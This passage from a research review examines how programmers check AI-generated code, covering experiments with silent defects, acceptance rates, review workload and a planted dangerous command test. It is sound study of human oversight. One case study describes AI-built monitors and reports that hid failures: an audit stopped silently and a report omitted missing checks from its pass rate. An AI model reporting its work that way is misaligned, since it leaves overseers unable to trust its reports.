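A company that only adds a notice about automation bias to its manual is therefore unlikely to prevent many errors. It would do better to put the relevant evidence beside the advice and make wrong advice easy to override. It could then test these changes by giving users cases with known mistakes and counting how often they accept wrong advice and reject right advice.

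## How often programmers accept faulty AI code

Few researchers have given programmers AI-written code with known mistakes and counted how often they accept it. In a 2026 experiment of this kind, participants submitted faulty code in about 60 percent of the tasks where the mistake had no visible sign. Most other figures on AI coding measure something else, such as the security of finished programs or the share of suggestions that programmers accept.

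### Commission and omission errors in code

In programming, accepting a wrong suggestion is a commission error, and missing a fault that neither the assistant nor the tests flagged is an omission error. The same mistake can be both. Suppose a coding agent writes a billing function that ignores refunds, and the tests pass because none includes a refund. A programmer who releases the function makes both errors, so a study that counted both would count one mistake twice. Counting the faulty functions that people release is simpler.

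Programmers can check code more easily than doctors can check a diagnosis, because they can run it on a hundred inputs in seconds without harming anyone. But these runs only reveal faults that the chosen inputs trigger. Running a billing function on ordinary charges won't reveal that it ignores refunds, and a function can return all the right answers and still have a security flaw.

Accepting a mistake can also take less effort in programming than in medicine. A doctor who gets a wrong recommendation still has to write the prescription, whereas many coding agents edit the file directly. The agent's code stays in place unless the programmer removes it, so a programmer can accept a mistake without deciding to.

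Researchers can rarely count negative consultations among programmers, because there is usually no first answer to compare with the AI's code.

### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent produced correct code for two functions, code with a silent defect for two, and code that visibly failed for two.

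Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could not finish a task until the code passed a set of automatic checks. These checks detected the visible failures, which a comment explained, but not the silent defects. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

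One participant did not work on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 such tasks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39 percent) and handed over faulty code in the other 43 (61 percent).

| Purpose of the function | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |
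| List who attended each class | Dropped members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) |
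| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The overall rate depends heavily on which six defects were used, because most participants would have seemed careful if all six had been like the refund defect, and almost none would have if all six had been like the timetable defect. The ECG experiments in the 2012 review had the same weakness, because they contained only 16 computer mistakes.

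Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but give no rate. A high rate would mean little, because participants could not finish the task until the checks passed.

### What participants checked

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks, but many of their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. The paper's counts allow a breakdown of the 43 failures.

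| What the participant did | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Not all of these cases are automation bias. The participants in the last row knew that the code was wrong, and those who tested for a different risk did look for independent evidence, but not of the actual defect. The five who saw evidence of the defect but missed its meaning resemble the students who opened the right page of the drug reference and still prescribed the dangerous medicine.

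Automation bias is most plausible in the 29 tasks (41 percent of those with silent defects) in which participants made no targeted check. Some of these participants asked the agent to "check" its own code without naming anything to look for. This may add no independent evidence, since an agent that misunderstood a requirement can misunderstand it again. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) also reports that some programmers ask a model to explain its code and do no other validation.

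Successful checks were more specific. In the billing task, a participant could enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total was zero. Rerunning the supplied example could miss the defect, and so could a sensible test of cancelled charges.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of the difference is probably time spent on the repair, so it overstates how much longer they spent checking. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62 percent, compared with 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

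### Confidence, feedback and programming skill

Participants were usually confident in the faulty code they submitted. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed it.

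Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

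After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks more often addressed a specific requirement (in 63 percent of tasks, up from 50), and participants recognised more of the defects. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. The 28 percent figure may therefore better reflect ordinary work, where programmers aren't told that the agent has been making mistakes. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement.

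A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. This fits the idea that recent results strongly affect trust. However, one success should only partly restore trust, and 1 in 11 is well below the overall rate of 39 percent. The 1 in 11 result comes from only six people, and the tasks differed between the two groups, so some of the difference is probably due to chance.

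Better programmers fixed more silent defects. The rate was 17 percent among beginners, 39 percent among intermediate programmers and 57 percent among advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Biased actions in ordinary programming

The participants in that experiment worked on small invented tasks. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers, half students and half professionals, work on their own or open-source projects. Each developer worked for an hour with a language model of their choice while thinking aloud, then answered questions about what they had done.

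The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, each a distinct step towards a single goal, such as reading code, writing a prompt or adopting a suggestion. To decide which actions were biased, they narrowed a list of 239 biases to the 90 that seemed relevant to working with a language model and grouped these into 15 categories. Two of the researchers then labelled the actions and discussed them until they agreed.

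They judged 983 of the actions (48.8 percent) to be biased. The rate was 56.4 percent for the 808 actions that involved a language model, and the counts imply about 44 percent for the rest. (The paper's abstract presents 56.4 percent as the share of biased actions that involved a model. That share is actually 46 percent.)

The choice of categories probably doesn't explain the gap. Some of the 15, such as treating an AI tool as if it were human, apply mainly to work with a model, so actions taken with a model have more ways to count as biased. But the researchers found a similar difference, 53.7 percent compared with about 43 percent, when they used ten categories from a study that predated these tools.

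The models may not have caused the difference. Developers may turn to a model when they are stuck or in a hurry, and they might have made biased decisions at those moments even without it. The statistical tests also treat the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people.

The category closest to automation bias is "suggester preference", a preference for suggestions from a more systematic or automated source without evidence that they are better. It includes automation bias and related tendencies such as deference to authority. The researchers found it in 102 of the 808 actions with a model (12.6 percent), by 10 of the 14 developers. One developer, who did not want to deal with HTML, asked ChatGPT for a complete solution in Python and pasted it in without review. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until he got a version that ran without errors.

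The 12.6 percent can include cases where a developer accepted good code for a bad reason, so it isn't an error rate. It may also leave out some automation bias. The most common category, "instant gratification", with 156 actions, includes accepting a model's code without reflection because the program runs, which could also be automation bias under the definition used for doctors. The two counts can't simply be added, because one action could belong to several categories.

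Zhou and colleagues also recorded which actions developers later undid, as a sign of wasted effort. Developers undid 29.8 percent of the biased actions with a model and 29.5 percent of all actions with a model, so whether an action was labelled biased hardly predicted whether they would undo it. For suggester preference, the figure was only about 22 percent. Perhaps most of those suggestions were good, or perhaps the developers did not notice the faults within the hour, in which case this measure would miss them.

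### Security with an early assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on trust in AI code, which concerns security. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model (not the later coding agent of the same name). The analysis covers 33 people with the assistant and 14 without it, most of them students. Everyone could search the web.

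| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 36 percent of participants with the assistant wrote code that let an attacker insert commands, compared with 7 percent of those without it. The assistant often built the database command by joining user input directly to other text, and participants copied the result. The group without the assistant had only 14 people, so the 7 percent represents one person.

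Across all five tasks, and after adjustment for experience, the odds of a secure answer with the AI assistant were about half the odds without it (interval 0.28 to 1.02 times). This result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the paper's description of the assistant group's code as "significantly less secure" overstates the evidence. The direction was consistent in four of the five tasks, so a real effect is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

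In every task, participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, the average security rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. In the task with the permitted folder, participants with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those with secure answers did (4.0 compared with 1.5). Like the users of the coding agent, these participants were confident in code with serious faults.

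In the folder task, participants who wrote secure code tended either to know the necessary step already or to find it on the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that those with the assistant may have searched less, which may explain some of their insecure code. Using advice in place of one's own search is part of the definition of automation bias. But the experiment can't show how often automation bias occurred, because the researchers compared finished answers and did not calculate what share of the assistant's insecure suggestions each participant accepted.

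*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that an earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues found only 10 percent more security bugs among people who wrote C code with an assistant than among those who wrote it without one. That agrees with Perry's result for C, where the assistant made no clear difference. The 2024 paper also cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5 to 27.3 percent. Better suggestions would reduce the number of insecure programs even if programmers checked no more carefully.

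Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, describe an audit of 200 applications made by "vibe coding", in which people say what they want in plain language and let AI do most of the programming. More than 90 percent had at least one vulnerability. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier results, because a whole application has many more places for a fault than a single function. If an application had 30 functions and each had an independent 8 percent chance of a vulnerability, 92 percent of such applications would have at least one. There is also no comparison figure for applications written by hand.

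### Why acceptance rates do not measure automation bias

Companies that make coding assistants can easily record how often programmers accept suggestions. A high acceptance rate does not necessarily indicate over-reliance, because programmers are right to accept good code.

Two programmers can have the same acceptance rate even if one accepts no faulty code and the other accepts all of it. Suppose each sees 100 suggestions, of which 80 are good. If the first accepts only the 80 good ones, and the second accepts 60 good ones and all 20 bad ones, both have an acceptance rate of 80 percent.

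The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as a suggestion. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that engineers at Meta accepted 22 percent of the suggestions from its assistant, CodeCompose. The count excludes suggestions shown for less than 750 milliseconds, because the engineers might not have had time to read them. Counting them would presumably have lowered the rate without any change in how the engineers judged the code.

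*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that suggestions were more likely to be accepted when the developer and project had high acceptance rates in the past. Those developers may trust the assistant too much, or they may work on tasks it does well.

Programmers can also accept code and then change it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) studied an assistant for writing instructions that automate computer systems. Users initially accepted 65.9 percent of suggestions. They kept 49.1 percent of all suggestions with less than half of the text changed, so they deleted or heavily rewrote about a quarter of what they had accepted. Some programmers probably accept a flawed suggestion on purpose because correcting it is quicker than writing from scratch, which is not automation bias.

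Counting the code that programmers keep is better than counting what they first accept, but it still doesn't separate good code from bad, because programmers keep faulty code when they don't notice the fault. An assistant could have high retention because its code is excellent or because its mistakes are hard to notice.

### What a comparable rate would require

To compare programmers with doctors, researchers would need to know which AI code is wrong and how often programmers make the same mistakes without AI. *Looks Fine to Me* identifies the faulty code, but everyone in the study used the agent, so it has no error rate for programmers working without AI.

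In the timetable task, 11 of 12 participants (92 percent) handed over code with the defect, but no comparison group did the task without the agent, so its effect on the error rate is unknown. The agent's code raised the error rate by 42 percentage points if 6 of 12 people working alone would have made the same mistake, but by only 8 points if 10 of 12 would have. People can make the same mistake as the software without seeing the software's answer, as the family doctors in Spain did when they reached the same wrong diagnosis in 40 percent of cases.

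People also miss many faults in code that other people write. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In 54 percent of code reviews, reviewers missed bugs in changes they approved. O'Brien and colleagues describe spreadsheet research from before language models, in which people were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a correct one. So when participants failed to fix 61 percent of silent defects, the difficulty of finding bugs may have mattered as much as trust in AI. The tasks are too different to compare the percentages directly.

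A suitable experiment would randomly assign programmers to write the same functions with correct AI code, with faulty AI code or alone. The researchers would test the finished functions for the specific faults planted in the AI code. The difference in faults between the group with faulty code and the group working alone would correspond to the comparison in the 2012 review. The group with correct code would show how much the assistant helps and how often people reject or spoil correct code.

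Counting negative consultations would be harder, but participants would not have to write every function twice. Before showing the AI code, the researchers could ask what the function should return for several inputs, including one that exposes the defect. If a participant answers that back-to-back classes must stay separate and then accepts code that merges them, they have given up a right answer. But the question might alert participants to the defect, so the researchers would need another group that is not asked the question.

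To estimate how many defects remain in finished code, the resulting rate would still have to be multiplied by how often the assistant is wrong. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* received faulty code in four of six tasks, far more often than programmers would tolerate from a tool at work. If an agent left a silent defect in 5 of every 100 functions and programmers missed 61 percent of these defects, about 3 in 100 finished functions would contain one. Programmers might miss a larger share from such an agent, because they would have little reason to check when 95 of every 100 functions were correct.

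## How experience and workload affect the checking of AI code

A programmer who has used an agent for months may have learned where it makes mistakes, or may have stopped looking for them. The 2012 review described both effects in medicine and aviation, where knowing the task generally protected people from automation bias, but knowing the system sometimes made them careless. There is less evidence from programming. The evidence on workload comes mainly from surveys and company records, which are better at measuring how much people check than how many faults they miss.

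### Beginners reading generated code

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 university students who had taken one introductory programming course. In each of five tasks, students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read code that Code Llama, a language model, had written for that function and predicted what the code would actually return for the same inputs. Half the code was faulty, and the researchers reminded students that it might be.

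Students correctly predicted all three outputs from the description in 95 of 160 tasks (59 percent), but from the code in only 52 (32.5 percent). In 55 tasks, they knew what the function should do but not what the code did. They also did significantly worse when the code was faulty.

That difference doesn't prove that faulty code is harder to read. When the code was correct, a student who understood the description could get full marks by repeating the earlier answers without reading the code. This didn't work when the code was faulty.

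Students do seem to have used the shortcut. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for the description and the code at least once when the code returned something else. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, although only three students said they had assumed that the code worked. Unfamiliar code could also explain some of these answers, since 18 students met Python features they did not know, and someone who can't follow a line of code may enter the intended output as a best guess. The count could also include students who misread the description of a correct function and gave the same wrong answer twice. Each student made 15 predictions about code, so "at least once" is a low threshold.

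Half of the students said they had noticed something wrong with a piece of code but couldn't work out what it would return. They got no marks for this, even though noticing a fault is enough to reject the code. The 32.5 percent therefore measures how well beginners read code, and they might accept faulty code less often than it suggests.

How often students used AI had no clear effect on their results, and the study had no experienced programmers for comparison. In the experiment with silent defects, experience with agents also made no measurable difference, but skilled programmers fixed far more defects than beginners did. Similarly, very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment performed best when the suggestions were wrong.

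### Knowing the problem without knowing the code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A language model read each session and rated the user's expertise at the task. Someone who understood the problem well could count as an expert without being able to program. For example, an accountant who had never used Python could qualify by specifying exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

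On similar tasks, novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and detected firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

The comparison is partly circular. The model rated users' expertise from signs such as what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it. A user who catches a mistake therefore looks more expert and is also more likely to get working code. Passing tests is also poor evidence that code has no silent defects, so some verified successes may contain them.

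Knowledge of the problem also helps only with behaviour that the user can see. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without software training who used agents to build a system for a healthcare practice. She could open a scheduling page and judge whether it worked, but she couldn't see whether the backups were usable. Several monitors confirmed only that backup steps had happened. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and a report left missing checks out of its pass rate. This is a single case, but anyone who can't read the code depends on such monitors and reports, and is exposed to omission errors when they are wrong.

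### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or edits a file, or the user can let it act without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one instruction from the user and the work that follows it), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's study.

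Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users tend to approve each action in advance, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

The higher interruption rate may not mean closer supervision, because experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn. In the later analysis of expertise, a typical prompt led to about five actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. If the same applied to new and experienced users, new users would interrupt about 1 time per 100 actions (0.05/5) and experienced users about 0.75 times per 100 (0.09/12). This is only a rough illustration, because expertise at a task differs from experience with Claude Code, but it shows how the trend could reverse if interruptions were counted per action instead of per turn.

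The pattern could reflect calibrated trust, since users may have learned that the agent handles routine edits well and saved their attention for riskier work. It could equally reflect complacency if they stopped watching most of the work and interrupted only when a mistake was obvious. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 50 of 1,000 turns, and two experienced users each interrupt it 90 times.

| | Calibrated user | Complacent user |
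| --- | --- | --- |
| Interruptions when the agent was going wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Interruptions for other reasons | 45 | 80 |
| Mistakes missed | 5 | 40 |

Both users have an interruption rate of 9 percent. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know when the agent was wrong, including when the user did not notice. They could find out by having experts inspect a random sample of turns or by planting harmless mistakes. They would need to follow the same people over time, because those who reach hundreds of sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. They would also need to know whether users approve actions automatically mainly when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

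### How well trust follows reliability

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed coding-agent users about how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Fifty-three percent of respondents allowed high autonomy for testing, compared with 39 percent for security and compliance. But differences between people explained 27.6 percent of the variation in the ratings, while average differences between kinds of work explained 2.1 percent. Some people evidently trust agents much more than others do, whatever the task. The remaining 70 percent could include sensible adjustments each person makes from task to task, so this is only weak evidence that trust is poorly calibrated.

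Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested calibration more directly, though outside programming, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and failed in one, three or five of ten attempts. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

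Someone who expected the same success rates to continue and cared only about the average payoff would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The participants' bids moved in the right direction, but by 6 cents instead of 20. They might reasonably have expected less success than they had seen, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool. They also saw every failure, whereas programmers cannot learn from defects they never discover.

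### Dangerous commands among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. As with acceptance rates for code suggestions, the 97 percent approval rate alone is not evidence of complacency. The gap between the two figures is also hard to interpret, because users may reject a harmless plan when they want something different.

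A test with a known right answer is more informative. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with people no longer reading repeated requests, although testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because 83 percent would still have approved the command if everyone had done as well as the early group.

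These people worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not harm anything of theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers with their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change. In August 2026, it made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so the agent no longer asks about each action. Automatic approval will now be a weaker sign of trust, because many users will never have chosen it.

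### What users report about their workload

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Fifty-five percent found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51 percent found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

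About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. Of these, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, so how carefully someone reviews code seems to be a poor predictor of how carefully they approve actions. Reviewing the code is not enough to catch every harmful action, because a command can delete a database or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

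The 61 percent combines seven types of action, so it is higher than the rate for any one of them. Across the whole sample, the share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside services. Some of these approvals are probably reasonable, because a familiar command may need only a glance.

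Other results are harder to explain as calibrated trust. Respondents who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. People who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to approve at least one type of action without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who did not). This difference remained after adjustment for how long and how often they had used agents.

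Agents had reduced the workload of 83 percent of survey respondents, but 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Respondents who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to approve code they did not understand. This agrees with the older research on complacency, but the correlation was weak (0.24), and it is unclear from the survey which came first.

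All of these figures are self-reported, and people may differ in what they call careful. The respondents also chose to take part. The researchers recruited them mainly through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and included only current users of agents. They rejected almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, completed too quickly or otherwise suspect. The percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

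### Twice as many changes per reviewer

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose head of technology had set a goal of doubling productivity with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the median request grew from 35 lines to 61.

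The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times. That left about twice as many requests per reviewer. But the share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, so the number that each reviewer actually reviewed grew less:

3.1 × (0.68/0.89) / 1.5 = 1.6

Most of this increase came from approvals without a written comment. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout the period but roughly doubled their silent approvals. Meanwhile, the share of requests that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

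This looks like complacency, but the evidence is incomplete, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did other rough signs of trouble. That is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, developers reverse only the changes whose faults they notice, so a silent defect that both the reviewer and the automated review missed would not appear in the company's records.

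Engineers at different levels of seniority had similar increases in output after adopting AI. Output here means how much code they submitted, so the result doesn't show whether senior engineers checked that code better.

In public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, however, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of accepted agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Agent-written code got more or less independent review than human-written code depending on whether the person who had instructed the agent counted as an independent reviewer.

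In company projects, too, the results depend on the measure used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Comments per thousand lines also fell for human-written code, so any decline in thoroughness was not limited to AI code.

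Review workload has probably increased in many projects. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of 239 respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Automated review does not necessarily reduce this load. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that project maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests, and 14 percent more comments per request, after their project adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that heavy workloads may also lead people to use AI for reviews.

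### Time spent checking and mistaken estimates of time saved

Wu and colleagues cite a study of an earlier tool, Copilot, in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. At that rate, a programmer would spend eight hours on verification in 40 hours of work. Checking twice as much code with the same care would take 16 hours, so a programmer without that time would have to check less of it or check it faster.

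Programmers may also misjudge whether AI tools save time overall. The best-known evidence is a trial from early 2025 by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Linkpost METR measuring the impact of early 2025 AI* describes how 16 developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own work, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (interval, 2 to 39 percent), yet the developers believed AI had made them faster.

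This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed. In a second study that began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason.

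The developers' expectations had some predictive value, however. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the later data and estimated a time saving of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Misjudging how long work with AI takes is different from automation bias. The developers in the first trial might have been slow because they checked the code carefully and corrected it. But a programmer who can't tell how long the work takes will also find it hard to judge whether a check is worth the effort.

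### How far the 2012 findings apply to code

The protective effect of experience with a task carries over best from clinical decision support to AI coding. The evidence is still limited, because the silent-defect experiment had few beginners and few advanced programmers, and the two groups may have differed in more than skill.

The effect of experience with a system is as uncertain for code as it was in the review. The Claude Code records could reflect either calibrated trust or complacency. Neither the beginner study nor the silent-defect experiment followed the same people through months of mostly good results, when complacency should appear.

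The evidence on workload again fits complacency better than acceptance of wrong advice. As the volume of code grew, human review covered less of it and produced fewer comments per change, but none of these studies tested time pressure or counted the defects that reviewers missed under light and heavy workloads. To separate the effect of a long queue from the effect of being rushed, an experiment could give reviewers the same faulty pull requests among either five or twenty others, with the same time per request in one condition and the same total time in another.

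Lyell and Coiera found that people over-rely on advice that is hard to check. This probably applies to AI code too, since more than half of the surveyed users had difficulty reviewing large changes. But the difficulty was self-reported, and nobody measured whether it led users to accept more faults.

A coding agent produces more material for people to check, whereas software that reads ECGs leaves a doctor with the same number of tracings to read. The time saved in writing code can therefore lead to a longer queue for review, and the person who saves the time is often not the one who has to do the checking.

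## Ways to improve the checking of AI code

Programmers with more AI code than they have time to check need to find faults faster, or to make the faults they miss less harmful. Researchers have tested several tools for finding faults, mostly in experiments with 30 people or fewer. Some changed what programmers looked at, or how they felt about the code, but were not shown to reduce the number of faults programmers accepted.

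### Highlighting uncertain code

Confidence displays helped some users of older decision aids, and a code editor can similarly highlight the parts of a suggestion that are most likely to be wrong. These parts are hard to identify. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. A low probability can indicate a mistake, but it can also mean that several options were good. For example, the name of a new variable often has a low probability because many names would work.

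*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlighting low-probability tokens with highlighting tokens that programmers were likely to edit. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three faulty suggestions from Codex, one with each kind of highlight and one with none, and had up to ten minutes for each. To predict the edits, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to fix the same suggestions, and highlighted the tokens that at least four out of six had changed.

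| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Only the highlights on likely edits helped. With them, programmers finished significantly faster than with low-probability highlights and added significantly less code than with no highlights. They also kept 35 percent of the highlighted tokens, compared with 54 percent when the same tokens had no highlight. But the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that highlights reduced faults. The time limit may have hidden a benefit, because it cut off 44 percent of programmers with likely-edit highlights and 70 percent in each of the other conditions.

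This was also a best case, because the predictions came from people who had worked on the same code. A product would have to predict edits to new code, and it could learn only from mistakes that programmers notice. If programmers usually miss a certain kind of silent defect, the product wouldn't highlight it.

Several participants took unhighlighted code to be correct. Highlights also can't mark code that is missing. In one task, some programmers submitted code that passed the tests but mishandled a special case that the suggestion had left out. This happened about as often without highlights, but programmers who made the mistake submitted their code sooner when they had likely-edit highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that highlights might only shift automation bias from the code to the highlights.

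Later research has looked for better measures of uncertainty. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating several programs for the same request, running them on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. If seven of ten billing functions subtract a refund and three ignore it, the disagreement is a reason to check. But if the model misunderstands the request in the same way every time, all ten programs will agree and the measured uncertainty will be low even though the code is wrong. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) studied whether uncertainty can be used to decide when a model should revise its own code, and reports a strong negative result for uncertainty-based methods.

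Other tools direct human reviewers to risky parts of a change. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), a tool called Spotlight was 3.3 times as likely as a basic AI reviewer to place one of its top five findings on the location of a real defect. This measures only where the tool points, and reviewers might still look at the right line without recognising the defect. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports on highlights added to a working review tool, where 48 of the 55 pieces of feedback were negative. Users complained about highlights on test files and routine code. Some highlights may even have marked code that lowered the model's risk estimate. The feedback came from a small, self-selected group and covers only opinions, so it can't show whether the highlights helped anyone find defects.

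### Choosing between explained alternatives

A highlight alone leaves the programmer to work out what might be wrong. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that also offers alternatives. A second model estimates which alternatives would significantly change the program, so the assistant highlights a choice between two ways of protecting passwords but not a choice between two variable names. The programmer can then open a list of the alternatives, each with a short explanation.

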